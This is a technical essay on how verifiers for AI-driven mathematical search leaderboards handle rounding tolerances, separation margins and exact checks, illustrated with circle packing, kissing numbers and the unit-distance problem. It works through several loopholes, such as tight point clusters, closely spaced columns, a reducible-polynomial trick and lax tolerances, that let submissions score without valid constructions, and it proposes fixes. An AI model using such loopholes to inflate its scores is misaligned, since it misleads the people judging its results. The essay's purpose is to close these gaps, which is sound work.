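| Minimum improvement | Stops a leaderboard from changing hands over trivial gains | EinsteinArena's threshold δ, which differs from problem to problem |

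On EinsteinArena, an agent has to beat the leading score by δ to take first place, though a smaller gain still improves the agent's own entry. Bianchi and colleagues set δ low enough to encourage gradual progress and high enough that discrepancies between computers don't decide first place. Agents raised the best known distance in the Tammes problem for 50 points from 0.5134719 to 0.5134721. A threshold of 10⁻⁶ would have kept that result out of first place, even though the gain is about a billion times larger than a rounding error. The threshold doesn't test validity, and an invalid packing can clear any threshold if the tolerance is generous enough.

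Some tolerances are much larger than rounding error requires. A popular test problem for AI search systems is to pack 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the evaluator in OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, allows an error of 10⁻⁶, ShinkaEvolve allows 10⁻⁷, and AlphaEvolve allows none. However, *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) gives 10⁻⁶ for its main run. *EurekAgent* (2026) still uses 10⁻⁶. Rounding errors in a unit square are around 10⁻¹⁶, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ accepts circles that overlap by far more than rounding could explain.

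A tolerance of τ can raise the best score for n circles by at least nτ/2. If we increase every radius in a valid packing by τ/2, each pair of circles overlaps by at most τ and each circle sticks out of the square by at most τ/2, so the verifier still accepts the packing. The tolerance can add at most nτ to the best valid score, because reducing every radius by τ makes any accepted packing valid, provided the radii stay positive. For 26 circles and τ = 10⁻⁶, the largest possible gain is therefore between 0.000013 and 0.000026.

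Gains of that size determine who holds the record. *ThetaEvolve* lists ShinkaEvolve's 2.635983283 as the best known value. The best score that Bianchi and colleagues list, under a rule stated without any tolerance, is 2.635983085, lower by about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Even a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ allows the score to rise by at least 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ without a better packing, so the higher figure isn't evidence of one. With AlphaEvolve's exact verification code, *ShinkaEvolve* reports 2.635977709, which is below both.

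When the score is a number of spheres, accepting distances down to 2 − τ admits configurations in which spheres overlap, and a configuration with even a slight overlap proves nothing about the kissing number. Requiring distances of at least 2 + τ rejects every configuration in which outer spheres touch. The only way to fit six coins around a seventh is with each coin touching its neighbours, so this rule would give a kissing number of 5 for the plane. It would also reject the 604-sphere configuration in dimension 11, which has many exact contacts.

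The stricter rule does little harm in a search that can adjust the radii. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) requires its optimiser to keep the centres of each pair of circles at least rᵢ + rⱼ + ε apart, to avoid numerical problems when circles touch. This makes the radii slightly too small and lowers the score slightly.

A tolerance τ is sound if it is a proven limit on the error of the computed distance. The true distance is then certainly large enough if the computed distance is above 2 + τ, and certainly too small if it is below 2 − τ. Between those values, the verifier needs more digits or an exact test. Georgiev and colleagues weighed the same tradeoff in a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, where they tried both a fast, "leaky" floating-point verifier and a slower one that used exact fractions.

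### The near-valid 594 spheres

On 8 April 2026, an EinsteinArena agent called alpha_omega_agents submitted a configuration that fell into this undecided range. The task was to place 594 spheres in dimension 11, one more than the record. The new arrangement cut the overlap penalty from about 0.156 to 0.0119, but the spheres still overlapped slightly. Bianchi and colleagues count 17,088 active pairs in this family of configurations, meaning pairs at or near the limit. If the penalty were spread evenly over these pairs, each would overlap by about 7 × 10⁻⁷. A verifier using the circle-packing tolerance of 10⁻⁶ might well have accepted the arrangement as valid.

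Several agents then reduced the overlaps by many orders of magnitude without changing which pairs were active. One of them, KawaiiCorgi, replaced the penalty with an easier function to minimise. The centres of two touching outer spheres have an inner product of 2, so the agent minimised the sum of (cᵢ·cⱼ − 2)², using a linear approximation and a standard least-squares routine called LSQR. (The printed formula sums over all pairs. The agent presumably used only the touching ones, since at most 11 vectors in dimension 11 can all be 60 degrees apart from one another.)

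Just below 2, doubles are 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so the verifier could not detect overlaps much smaller than that. Rounding can also make exact contacts look like overlaps. If it made half of the 17,088 distances too short by one unit in the last place, a valid configuration would have a penalty of about 2 × 10⁻¹². Below that level, a double-precision penalty may consist mostly of rounding error.

The platform's operators rebuilt the verifier overnight, while agents were still submitting. It now computes the overlaps to 80 digits with Python's `Decimal` type and uses exact arithmetic for integer submissions. The extra digits help only if the verifier reads the file without rounding the numbers. Python's JSON reader converts decimals to doubles by default, and the resulting error in the seventeenth digit would remain if the verifier converted them to `Decimal` afterwards.

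With the new verifier, KawaiiCorgi's method reduced the penalty to about 10⁻⁵⁰, which was still not zero. The agent then noticed that most of the inner products were extremely close to simple integers such as −2, 0 and 1, and rounding them to those integers gave a configuration with a penalty of exactly zero.

The two accounts of the episode differ. Together AI's blog post *EinsteinArena* (13 April 2026) says that the least-squares step began from a loss of 10⁻¹³, while Bianchi and colleagues say about 10⁻¹⁰. The post describes the snapping in terms of coordinates and credits several agents, whereas the paper describes it in terms of inner products and credits KawaiiCorgi. The post also goes straight to 604 spheres and credits the agents. In the paper, the agents reached 594 through open collaboration, and the researchers then "had agents build on their result" to reach 604. These differences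 don't affect the mathematics, since anyone can check the final configuration.

### From a small penalty to a proof

Georgiev and colleagues write that, in a similar search, a kissing configuration with a loss below about 10⁻²⁰ "was enough" for simple mathematical results to prove that an exact solution exists. They refer for details to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper that introduced the system. The EinsteinArena agents had a loss of 10⁻⁵⁰ and still needed another step, because whether a small loss is enough depends on what else is known about the configuration.

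A small numerical error does not prove that an exact solution exists. For example, x² + 10⁻⁶⁰ = 0 has no real solution, but x = 0 satisfies it to within 10⁻⁶⁰. Similarly, if 594 spheres did not fit, the smallest possible penalty would be positive, but nobody could know in advance that it was larger than 10⁻⁵⁰. General gap bounds for algebraic numbers apply here, but with thousands of unknown coordinates they are far too small to help.

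What the proof needs is room to move. Put five coins around a sixth, with two of them overlapping slightly and gaps elsewhere. Sliding one coin into a gap removes the overlap, so an exact arrangement exists. In general, suppose that all the overlaps are at most ε, and that there is a way to move the spheres which, after a movement of size s, has lengthened every distance near or below 2 by at least κs − Cs². Here κ measures how fast the spheres come apart and C allows for the curvature of their paths. Moving by s = 2ε/κ lengthens each of these distances by at least

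2ε − 4Cε²/κ²,

which is at least ε whenever ε ≤ κ²/(4C). The overlaps are then gone. (The remaining pairs must start far enough apart that the movement does not bring them into contact.) With ε = 10⁻²⁰, this works as long as κ is at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the square root of C, which is a very weak requirement. The figure 10⁻²⁰ is therefore reasonable but has no special status. A configuration with more freedom would need less precision, and one with no freedom would gain nothing from more.

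If every distance exceeds 2 by some positive amount, multiplying all the coordinates by 10ᵏ and rounding them to integers can turn the decimals into a certificate. In dimension 11, rounding changes each distance by at most 3.4 units and each norm by at most 1.7. If the original distances all exceeded 2 by at least 5.1 × 10⁻ᵏ, the smallest distance between the integer points is at least their largest norm, so they pass the whole-number test for kissing configurations. Any positive excess over 2 is enough if k is large enough.

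Six coins around a seventh have no room to slide apart. The six angles between neighbors add up to 360 degrees, so widening one narrows another. If a program finds angles of 59.9999999 and 60.0000001 degrees, sliding the coins can't prove that all six fit. Someone has to guess that the true angles are all 60 degrees and then check it.

The 594-sphere configuration appears to be of this tight kind. Another standard method treats every contact as an equation and proves that an exact solution lies near the approximate one, but it works only if there are at least as many unknowns as independent equations. A centre at a fixed distance from the origin in dimension 11 has 10 degrees of freedom, so 594 centres have 5,940, of which 55 rotate the whole configuration. That leaves 5,885 unknowns for 17,088 possible contacts. No exact solution should exist unless most of the equations follow from the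 others, and showing that they do requires finding the hidden structure, which the integers provided.

Snapping a computed value to a nearby exact one is a guess until an exact check confirms it. Some inner products in the 604-sphere configuration are irrational numbers near 1.943, so rounding them to 2 would be wrong. Rounding a table of inner products, unlike rounding coordinates, can also produce a table that doesn't match any set of points in 11 dimensions. The rounded table matches such a set only if it has rank at most 11 and no negative eigenvalues.

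Some configurations with irrational coordinates can be rewritten with integer coordinates. In dimension 38, *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32-35 and 37-39* replaces each of the last 14 coordinates, y, with two coordinates equal to y/√2. The squares of these two coordinates add up to y², so every distance stays the same, and a coordinate such as 3√2 becomes the pair 3, 3. The points then have integer coordinates in dimension 52, and the program can test every angle exactly.

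### Shrinking the circles

Circle packings are much easier to fix. If the worst overlap or protrusion is v, reducing every radius by v makes the packing valid and lowers the score by nv. For 26 circles and v = 10⁻¹², the loss is a negligible 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹. *ThetaEvolve* recommends this kind of shrinking for converting results found with a tolerance into results without one.

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite a packing program. A separate checker then tests the output with zero tolerance, recomputes the sum of the radii and applies a "strict feasibility shrink". Sander reports ten new records for between 101 and 114 circles, all accepted by the record-keeping site Packomania. The gains are too large to come from a tolerance. At 101 circles the sum rose by about 0.125, while a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could add at most 0.0001.

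Shrinking the circles is useful even after a zero-tolerance test, because the test itself rounds and can pass a true overlap of 10⁻¹⁸. Shrinking them by somewhat more than the rounding error removes such overlaps. The alternative is an exact test with Python's `Fraction` type. Every double is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, and the condition (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so `Fraction` can evaluate it without rounding.

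The amount of shrinking matters when records are close. One of the programs in *EvoDuet* (2026) shrinks all 26 radii by the same proportion until every condition holds strictly, and reaches a sum of 2.635983085, which matches the reference value to within 10⁻⁹. A comment in its code mentions an earlier shrink of 0.05 per cent, which would have reduced the sum by about 0.0013, most of the margin by which AlphaEvolve beat the previous record of 2.634.

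None of this works for the kissing problem, because the score is the number of spheres and their size is fixed. Shrinking the whole configuration, including the central sphere, preserves every angle, so two spheres whose centres are 59.9999999 degrees apart still overlap. Shrinking only the outer spheres changes the problem. For example, seven coins fit around an eighth if they have about 77 per cent of its radius, but the kissing number of the plane is still 6. Deleting one sphere from each overlapping pair gives a valid configuration with fewer spheres, but the near-valid configuration of 594 could lose only one before falling back to the old record.

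## Exact distinctness or a positive separation

Choosing a rounding tolerance does not settle whether points should have to be a minimum distance apart. The Tammes and kissing problems include a minimum distance in their statements, but many problems ask only for n distinct points. For those problems there is a simple argument, correct for some scores and badly wrong for others, that requiring distinctness achieves nothing and a verifier should require a positive separation margin instead.

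### The argument for a margin

Suppose we want to place four points in the interval [0, 1] to maximize the sum of the six distances between them. The maximum is 4, reached by putting two points at 0 and two at 1. A distinctness rule excludes that answer but accepts 0, ε, 1 − ε and 1 for any small ε > 0, which gives a total of 4 − 2ε. With ε = 10⁻¹², the rule lowers the total by only two trillionths, and the points are still two pairs of duplicates for any practical purpose.

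The general argument has three steps:

1. Moving the copies apart by a tiny amount turns any list with repeats into one without.
2. If the score is continuous, a small enough movement changes it as little as we like.
3. The best attainable value is therefore the same with or without a distinctness rule, so the rule excludes nothing of substance.

A margin also guarantees that a best answer exists if the score is continuous and the points lie in a bounded region that includes its boundary. This is because the margin is a closed condition, meaning that the limit of any sequence of lists that satisfy it also satisfies it. Distinctness is not closed, since the lists 0, 1/k, 1 − 1/k, 1 are distinct for every k from 3 upwards but approach 0, 0, 1, 1. In the example, a margin of δ (up to 1/3) makes 0, δ, 1 − δ, 1 the best answer, with a total of 4 − 2δ. Under the distinctness rule, the totals 4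 − 2/k keep rising without reaching 4, so agents on a leaderboard could keep overtaking one another by moving their points closer together.

The argument needs room to move the copies, which binary words and points with integer coordinates don't have.

Even where all three steps hold, they don't show that a margin is the right rule. If requiring distinct points doesn't change the best value, a verifier could just as well allow repeats. Allowing repeats also gives a closed condition, and the maximum of 4 is then attained. A margin changes the problem to one whose answer is 4 − 2δ. This makes sense if the points stand for antennas that cannot share a mast. But if crowding the points into the two ends is the best answer to the question as stated, a margin rules it out.

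### A count that jumps

Continuity is the step that fails most seriously. In his unit-distance problem of 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. If each corner of an equilateral triangle with side 1 is listed twice, the six entries form 12 pairs at distance 1. Shifting the second copy of the triangle preserves the three unit distances within each copy, but almost any shift, however small, breaks all six between the copies, so the count drops from 12 to 6. Six distinct points can have at most nine pairs at distance 1.

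The answer to the problem depends heavily on which points and distances the verifier accepts:

| Points | Distances that count | Largest number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats allowed | Exactly 1 | About n²/3 |
| Distinct | Within a small tolerance of 1 | About n²/3 |
| Distinct | Exactly 1 | At most a constant times n^(4/3) |
| At least δ apart, with δ fixed | Exactly 1 | At most πn/δ |
| At least δ apart, with δ up to about 8/n² | Between 1 and 1 + δ | About n²/4, for large n |

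With repeats allowed, a list can contain each corner of the triangle n/3 times, which gives n²/3 pairs at distance 1. This is the maximum, because no four points in the plane are all at distance 1 from one another, and by a theorem of Pál Turán, a graph on n vertices in which no four are all joined has at most n²/3 edges. For distinct points, Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved the n^(4/3) bound in 1984. Distinctness is therefore essential to this problem, which is an easy exercise without it.

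The point about closed conditions does not apply here either. The number of unit distances among n points is a whole number between 0 and n(n − 1)/2, so some set of n points attains the maximum, with or without a margin.

### Three tight clusters

Exact distinctness is not enough if the verifier measures distances approximately. Suppose it counts a pair whenever the computed distance is within 10⁻⁹ of 1. Put 100 different points within 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of each corner of the triangle. Any two points from different clusters pass the test, so the 300 points score 30,000. (This loophole is derived by reasoning.)

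A simple counting argument proves that the score is false. Call two points neighbours if they are exactly 1 apart. Two unit circles with different centres cross in at most two places, so any two distinct points have at most two common neighbours. If the points have D neighbours on average, counting the pairs of neighbours around each point gives a total of at least 300 × D(D − 1)/2. This count includes each of the 44,850 pairs of points at most twice, so D(D − 1) is at most 598 and D is below 25. Any 300 distinct points therefore have at most 3,743 unit distances among them.

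*Two nearly equal distances in R^d*, by Erdős, Makai and Pach, shows that no arrangement gives more near-equal pairs than the three clusters. If the tolerance is a small enough fraction of the target distance, n points in the plane have at most about n²/3 pairs whose distance is within the tolerance of the target. The result does not require the points to be separated, so it covers repeated points as well as distinct ones. Making the distinctness test stricter removes none of the false pairs, but testing the distances exactly removes nearly all of them.

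### What a fixed margin would exclude

Requiring a minimum separation δ would also break up the clusters, but it would severely limit the number of unit distances. If points on a circle of radius 1 are at least δ apart, neighbouring points are also at least δ apart along the arc, so the circle holds at most 2π/δ of them. Each point in the list therefore has at most 2π/δ others at distance exactly 1. Summing over all n points and halving, since this counts each pair twice, gives at most πn/δ unit distances. For a fixed δ, this bound grows only in proportion to n.

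Every construction that grows faster than n must therefore have points that get closer and closer together as n increases. Erdős's own construction is an example. It starts from a square grid and rescales it so that some popular distance becomes 1. In a grid with spacing 1, the squared distance 65 occurs in many directions, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Dividing all the coordinates by √65 turns these distances into unit distances and reduces the spacing to about 0.124. For a 100 × 100 grid, the choice of distance matters a great deal:

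| Squared distance rescaled to 1 | Separation after rescaling | Unit distances among the 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19,800 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 38,808 |
| 65 | 0.124 | 72,144 |
| 1,105 | 0.030 | 98,176 |

A verifier with a margin of 0.05 would reject the last and best of these, although all of its unit distances are genuine.

The limit of πn/δ matters less for small n. Three hundred points have fewer than 25 unit neighbours each on average, so the limit excludes nothing unless δ is above about 0.25. A smaller δ may still reject the best configuration of 300 points, but the argument about circles doesn't prove that it will.

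### The counterexample of 2026

Erdős conjectured that his grid was essentially the best possible, meaning that any n points in the plane have at most n^(1 + C/log log n) unit distances for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model's construction has at least n^(1+c) unit distances for a fixed c > 0 and infinitely many n.

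The primary paper, OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, reproduces the prompt, which an AI system wrote. The prompt specifies "a finite set of distinct points" and distances equal to 1, but no minimum separation between points. This wording was crucial, because the conjecture would have been easy to disprove if points could repeat, by stacking them at the three corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1. It would have been almost as easy to prove with a fixed minimum separation δ, since there would then be at most πn/δ unit distances.

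The construction projects a high-dimensional grid to the plane. A simpler version starts with k unit vectors in the plane and takes the sum of every subset of them. There are 2^k subsets, and adding or removing one vector moves a sum by exactly 1. If the sums are all different, k = 20 gives 1,048,576 points and at least 10,485,760 unit distances. The points are the projected corners of a 20-dimensional cube. They all lie in a disc of radius 10, so some pair must be less than 0.02 apart.

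Projection can also merge points completely. For example, if three unit arrows point at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the sum of the outer two equals the middle one. The sums of the eight subsets then give only seven distinct points, a regular hexagon and its centre, with the centre listed twice. A program that treats each list entry as a separate point counts 18 unit distances, although eight distinct points have at most 14. The proof of the counterexample therefore has to show that its projection never merges points.

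OpenAI's proof builds the grid from a number field, a collection of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The numbers a + b√2 with a and b rational form a simple one. Each of its numbers has two versions, a + b√2 and a − b√2. In the fields that OpenAI uses, each number has f complex versions, leaving out mirror images. Writing these versions side by side as coordinates turns suitable numbers of the field into a regular grid in a space of f complex dimensions. The proof then goes as follows:

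1. It finds a set of at least e^(γf) numbers in the grid, for a fixed γ > 0, whose f versions all have absolute value 1.
2. It shifts the grid and keeps only the points whose coordinates all lie within a fixed distance R of zero.
3. Adding one of the special numbers moves every coordinate by exactly 1. Many points leave the region, but there are enough special numbers that the average point still has at least e^(γf/2) partners inside it.
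4. It keeps only the first coordinate, a complex number, and treats it as a point in the plane. Every pair from the previous step becomes a pair at distance 1.

The number of points, n, is at most e^(Bf) for a fixed B, so the number of partners per point is at least n^(γ/(2B)), a fixed power of n.

Different grid points have different first coordinates. If two grid points had the same first coordinate, their difference would be a number in the field whose first version is zero. Only zero has a version equal to zero, just as a + b√2 = 0 for rational a and b only when both are zero, so the two grid points would be the same. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, explicitly makes the same requirement by assuming that the projection is injective, meaning that it never sends two grid points to one place.

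The projected points are distinct but not well separated. The number 99 − 70√2 is about 0.005, while its conjugate, 99 + 70√2, is about 198, so two grid points can be far apart in one coordinate and nearly equal in another. OpenAI proves a minimum separation only in the high-dimensional space, where any two grid points differ by at least 1/D in some coordinate, for a fixed whole number D. The proof uses this to limit n, but the projection may not keep that coordinate. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the full grid is no longer discrete when projected to the plane, so its points come arbitrarily close to one another.

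The n points of each finite set lie in a disc whose radius R stays fixed as n grows, so some two of them are at most 2R/(√n − 1) apart. A check that requires a fixed positive separation therefore fails for large enough n. Each set still has a positive separation. For two distinct grid points, the product of the differences in the f coordinates is at least 1/D^f in absolute value. No difference exceeds 2R in absolute value, so the difference in the first coordinate is at least 1/(D^f (2R)^(f−1)). Similar gap bounds are used to compare numbers that involve square roots, and this one shrinks exponentially with f.

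The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues gives a lower exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin raised this to 1.014, which is still well below the upper exponent of 4/3. In *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, Senger (2026) tried to show that 4/3 is too high, but did not complete the proof.

### Nearly equal distances

A classical theorem shows that a margin helps surprisingly little when a verifier can measure distances only approximately. *Gaps in difference sets, and the graph of nearly equal distances* (Erdős, Makai and colleagues, 1991) considers points in the plane that are all at least 1 apart, and calls distances nearly equal if they differ by at most 1. *Nearly equal distances in the plane* (Erdős, Makai and Pach) restates the result that at most n²/4 pairs can have nearly equal distances once n is large enough. Sets with that many pairs exist,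 so the margin reduces the largest false count only from a third of n² to a quarter.

The best sets consist of two columns of points, far apart compared with their height. By Pythagoras' theorem, two points at horizontal distance 1 whose heights differ by a small h are about 1 + h²/2 apart. Suppose the verifier has a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ and a separation margin of 10⁻⁷, a hundred times larger. Suppose also that 150 points lie at x = 0 and 150 at x = 1, spaced 10⁻⁷ apart vertically. The heights differ by at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which adds only about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the distance. The verifier therefore accepts all 22,500 pairs between the columns as being at distance 1, about six times the proven maximum of 3,743. Raising both the margin and the vertical spacing to 10⁻⁵ reduces the count to 1,330.

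The margin eliminates the third cluster. Two clusters can each stretch at right angles to the line between them, which hardly changes the distances between the clusters. In the triangle, the lines from each cluster to the other two run in different directions, and no direction is at right angles to both.

The limit of n²/4 still holds when the distances may differ by up to a small constant times √n, with the points still at least 1 apart. The overall size of the set does make a difference. In *On the diameter of separated point sets with many nearly equal distances*, Pach, Radoičić and Vondrák (2005) found that if a fixed share of all the pairs in a separated set have nearly equal distances, the set must be at least a constant times n² across in the plane, and at least a constant times n in three-dimensional space. The requirement is weaker in space because two square grids of points can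 face each other in place of two columns.

In the unit-distance problem, a margin equal to the tolerance therefore prevents such quadratic counts only if it is large compared with 1/n² in the plane, or 1/n in space. Even then, it does not rule out smaller false counts, such as one of order n^1.9, that are still far above the true maximum.

Some problems need a minimum separation in their statement. Erdős and his co-authors required one because n points crowded into a tiny disc have all their distances nearly equal to zero. A similar exploit works against a verifier that counts how often a distance occurs and lets the submitter choose the distance. If repeated points are allowed, n copies of one point have all n(n − 1)/2 distances equal to 0. Requiring the chosen distance to be positive is enough when the distances must be exactly equal, but when they need only be nearly equal, the problem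 is trivial without a minimum separation.

### Exact distances

For the unit-distance problem, it is safest to test both distinctness and distance exactly. A verifier can accept points with integer coordinates and a positive integer m, and count the pairs whose squared distance is m. Dividing the coordinates by √m turns these distances into unit distances, but the program never has to compute the root. The rescaled grids in the table pass this test in full, and the clusters and columns no longer work because different integer points can't be arbitrarily close.

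Requiring integer coordinates also excludes some correct answers. No equilateral triangle in the plane has integer coordinates, because its area would then be rational. The area is √3m/4, where m is the squared side length, and this is irrational when m is an integer. Three points can therefore have at most two equal distances, instead of three. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge a similar loss in their incidence experiments, since some arrangements of points and lines do not fit on the integer grid. A verifier can allow equilateral triangles by also accepting points on a triangular grid. If a and b count the unit steps between two points in two directions 60 degrees apart, the squared distance is a² + ab + b², which is an integer.

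Replacing the tolerance with an exact comparison is much worse. Every double has a power of two as its denominator, and the only points with such coordinates at distance exactly 1 from the origin are (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). This is because a² + b² is divisible by 4 only if a and b are both even, so one can keep halving an integer solution of a² + b² = 4^k until it becomes one of these four. The point (0.6, 0.8) is at distance 1 from the origin in decimals, but not after conversion to doubles. A verifier that treated doubles as exact would find at most four unit neighbours for each point and reject nearly every good construction.

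Constructions like the 2026 counterexample need coordinates from larger number fields. A verifier can let submitters name a root s of a polynomial and write each coordinate as a combination of powers of s, but it must then check that the polynomial does not factor into polynomials of lower degree with rational coefficients. Suppose a submitter declares that s² = 4, with s = 2. The expressions 0, 2 − s and 4 − 2s all equal zero but have different coefficients, so a verifier that compares coefficients counts them as different numbers. With n/2 ways of writing 0 and n/2 ways of writing 1, the submitter gets n²/4 exact unit distances from two points. This loophole, too, is derived by reasoning. The check restores the property, which OpenAI's proof relies on, that an expression equals zero only if all its coefficients are zero.

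The distance formula must also be correct. In *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison states the new result in Lean as a task for others to prove. The statement uses a finite set with exactly n elements, which cannot contain repeats, and distances exactly equal to 1. Morrison's notes specify the ordinary Euclidean distance, not Lean's default for pairs of real numbers, which is the larger of the horizontal and vertical differences. Under that default, any point (0, y) is exactly 1 away from any point (1, z) when y and z are between 0 and 1. Two columns of n/2 distinct points each would then give n²/4 exact unit distances, so the theorem would be easy to prove but would no longer be about Erdős's problem.

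### Changing the score

When exact input is impractical, the verifier can remove the advantage of crowding points together instead of forbidding it. For example, the score in the convex-polygon search by Georgiev and colleagues divides the error in a vertex's four most similar distances by the square of the shortest side.

The error should be divided by the square of the spacing, for the same reason that the two columns work. Suppose four vertices with spacing s lie almost in a line, about 1 away from a fifth vertex, and the line is perpendicular to the direction from that vertex. Their distances from the fifth vertex exceed the shortest possible one by about s²/8 or 9s²/8, so the error is about s²/2. Moving the four points a thousand times closer together makes the error a million times smaller. Dividing the error by s would still leave a thousandfold improvement, but dividing it by s² gives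 about 1/2 for every spacing. Unlike a fixed margin, this rule rejects no polygon outright, and a true counterexample, with an error of zero, would score perfectly however short its sides were.

The same idea gives a better approximate test for unit distances. Let s be the separation of the submitted list, and count a pair only if its squared distance is within s²/4 of 1. In the two columns, pairs at equal heights still count, but a height difference of one step changes the squared distance by s², which exceeds the tolerance. The count falls from n²/4 to n/2. The verifier has to reject s = 0 separately, because stacks of copies at (0, 0) and (1, 0) pass even with a tolerance of zero.

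This test limits other arrangements too. Suppose two points lie at (−h/2, 0) and (h/2, 0), with h at most 1, and (x, y) counts as a unit neighbour of both. The squared distances from (x, y) to the two points differ by 2h|x|, so |x| is at most s²/(4h), which is at most s/4 because h is at least s. Their sum confines y to two intervals, one above the axis and one below, each shorter than s/2. Two common neighbours on the same side would be less than s apart, which is impossible. So two points no more than 1 apart have at most two common neighbours, as they do with exact unit circles, and the total count can't exceed a constant times n^(3/2).

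That is far below n²/4 but above the proven upper bound of order n^(4/3) for exact distances. The test is therefore good enough to guide a search, but a claimed record still needs exact coordinates.

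## How large the required separation should be

A verifier that requires a separation margin has to set it between two limits. Below the lower limit, rounding errors or the tolerance in another test let nearly coincident points have the same effect as repeated points. The upper limit is the largest separation that n points can have, since any larger margin rejects every submission.

### The floor

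Suppose no coordinate exceeds M in absolute value. Converting a decimal to a double changes it by up to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ M, so the difference between two coordinates can be wrong by twice that, and a distance in d dimensions by about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ M√d. The required separation should exceed this error, which is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the unit square and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for points in the plane with coordinates in the millions. If the program computes distances from norms and inner products, the required separation should be at least around 10⁻⁸ M, because that formula can return zero for points closer than this. Rounding sets no minimum for whole-number coordinates that the program stores exactly.

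A tolerance elsewhere in the verifier usually requires a much larger minimum separation. In a program that counts unit distances and accepts any distance within τ of 1, even a minimum separation of 100τ failed to exclude the two tight columns of points described earlier. This is because shifting a point slightly along its column hardly changes its distance to points in the other column.

The approximate test at the end of the last section avoids this by keeping the error in the squared distance below a quarter of the squared separation. If a distance is within τ of 1, its square is within about 2τ of 1, so the same guarantee holds for a fixed margin δ if 2τ ≤ δ²/4, or δ ≥ √(8τ). For τ = 10⁻⁹, δ must be at least about 0.00009, which is about 90,000 times τ. Making τ a hundred times smaller reduces this minimum only tenfold.

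### The ceiling in a square or a cube

Comparing volumes gives the ceiling. Place n points in a d-dimensional cube of side 1, all at least δ apart, and draw a ball of radius δ/2 around each. The balls do not overlap, and they all lie inside a cube of side 1 + δ. If V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, then

nV(δ/2)ᵈ ≤ (1 + δ)ᵈ.

For large n, this makes δ at most about 2/(nV)^(1/d).

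A second comparison shows that the bound is roughly right. If we keep adding points to the cube, each at least δ from all the others, until no more fit, then balls of radius δ around the n points cover the cube, so nVδᵈ is at least 1. A separation of 1/(nV)^(1/d) is therefore always possible. The two bounds differ by a factor of about 2, so the largest possible separation is of order n^(−1/d).

For a margin of 0.01 in the unit square, the first comparison allows at most 12,988 points. An inequality that Oler proved in 1961 is sharper, because it accounts for the gaps that discs leave between them. *On Linear-Size Guillotine-Separable Subsets of Fat Convex Objects, Disks, and Squares* (2026) states it for points at least 2 apart in any convex region. Rescaled to a margin δ, it allows at most

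2A/(√3δ²) + P/(2δ) + 1

points in a region with area A and perimeter P. *Packings of equal disks in a square torus* (2015) gives the version for a square, which for a margin of 0.01 allows 11,748 points. Rows in a triangular pattern come close to this. There is room for 116 rows, alternately of 101 and 100 points, which makes 11,658. A verifier that keeps the margin at 0.01 while n grows will therefore start rejecting every possible list somewhere between those two figures.

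The perimeter term matters in thin regions. In a strip of length 1 and width 0.001, the area term alone would allow only 11 points at a margin of 0.01, but 101 fit along one edge. The full formula allows 112.

With enough points, the separation that a tolerance requires can also reach the largest separation possible. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on unit distances, the same size as in some circle-packing evaluators, requires a minimum separation of about 0.0028. No more than about 145,000 points in the unit square can be that far apart. A problem with more points needs a smaller tolerance or an exact test.

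### The ceiling on a sphere

The dimension in these formulas is the dimension of the set the points must lie in, which may be smaller than the number of coordinates. *Nice point sets can have nasty Delaunay triangulations* compares three cases in three-dimensional space, using the ratio of the longest distance between points to the shortest. For n evenly spread points, this ratio grows like n^(1/3) in a solid region, n^(1/2) on a smooth surface and n on a smooth curve. For 1,000 points, these are 10, about 32 and 1,000, up to constant factors. A sphere in d dimensions is a surface of dimension d − 1, so the largest possible separation on it is of order n^(−1/(d−1)).

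On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, we use caps instead of balls. If n points are all at least an angle θ apart, caps of angular radius θ/2 around them do not overlap. Each cap has area 2π(1 − cos(θ/2)), and the whole sphere has area 4π, so n(1 − cos(θ/2)) is at most 2. For 50 points, cos(θ/2) is at least 0.96, so the straight-line separation 2 sin(θ/2) is at most 0.56.

László Fejes Tóth improved on this in 1943 by comparing triangles. Joining neighbouring points divides the sphere into at most 2n − 4 triangles, so their average area is at least 4π/(2n − 4). He proved that the separation cannot exceed the side of an equilateral spherical triangle with exactly that area. As a straight-line distance, this is

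√(4 − 1/sin²(πn/(6(n − 2)))).

The formula gives an upper bound of 1.633 for four points and 1.051 for twelve, which the tetrahedron and the icosahedron achieve. For 50 points the bound is 0.533, so a margin of 0.54 is impossible. The best separation that Bianchi and colleagues list for 50 points is 0.5134721, about 96 per cent of the bound, so a margin of 0.51 is possible. Nobody has shown whether 0.52 is possible, so a verifier with that margin would give credit only for a new record.

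However, a best-known separation can sometimes be improved. In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) tested evolved search programs on 90 spherical codes from Henry Cohn's online catalogue of records, in dimensions 8 to 16. Their strongest program improved 53 of them. For 296 points in dimension 16, it lowered the largest cosine from 0.30606 to 0.29865, which raises the separation from about 1.178 to 1.184. A verifier that rejected any separation above the catalogue's value as an error would have rejected this result.

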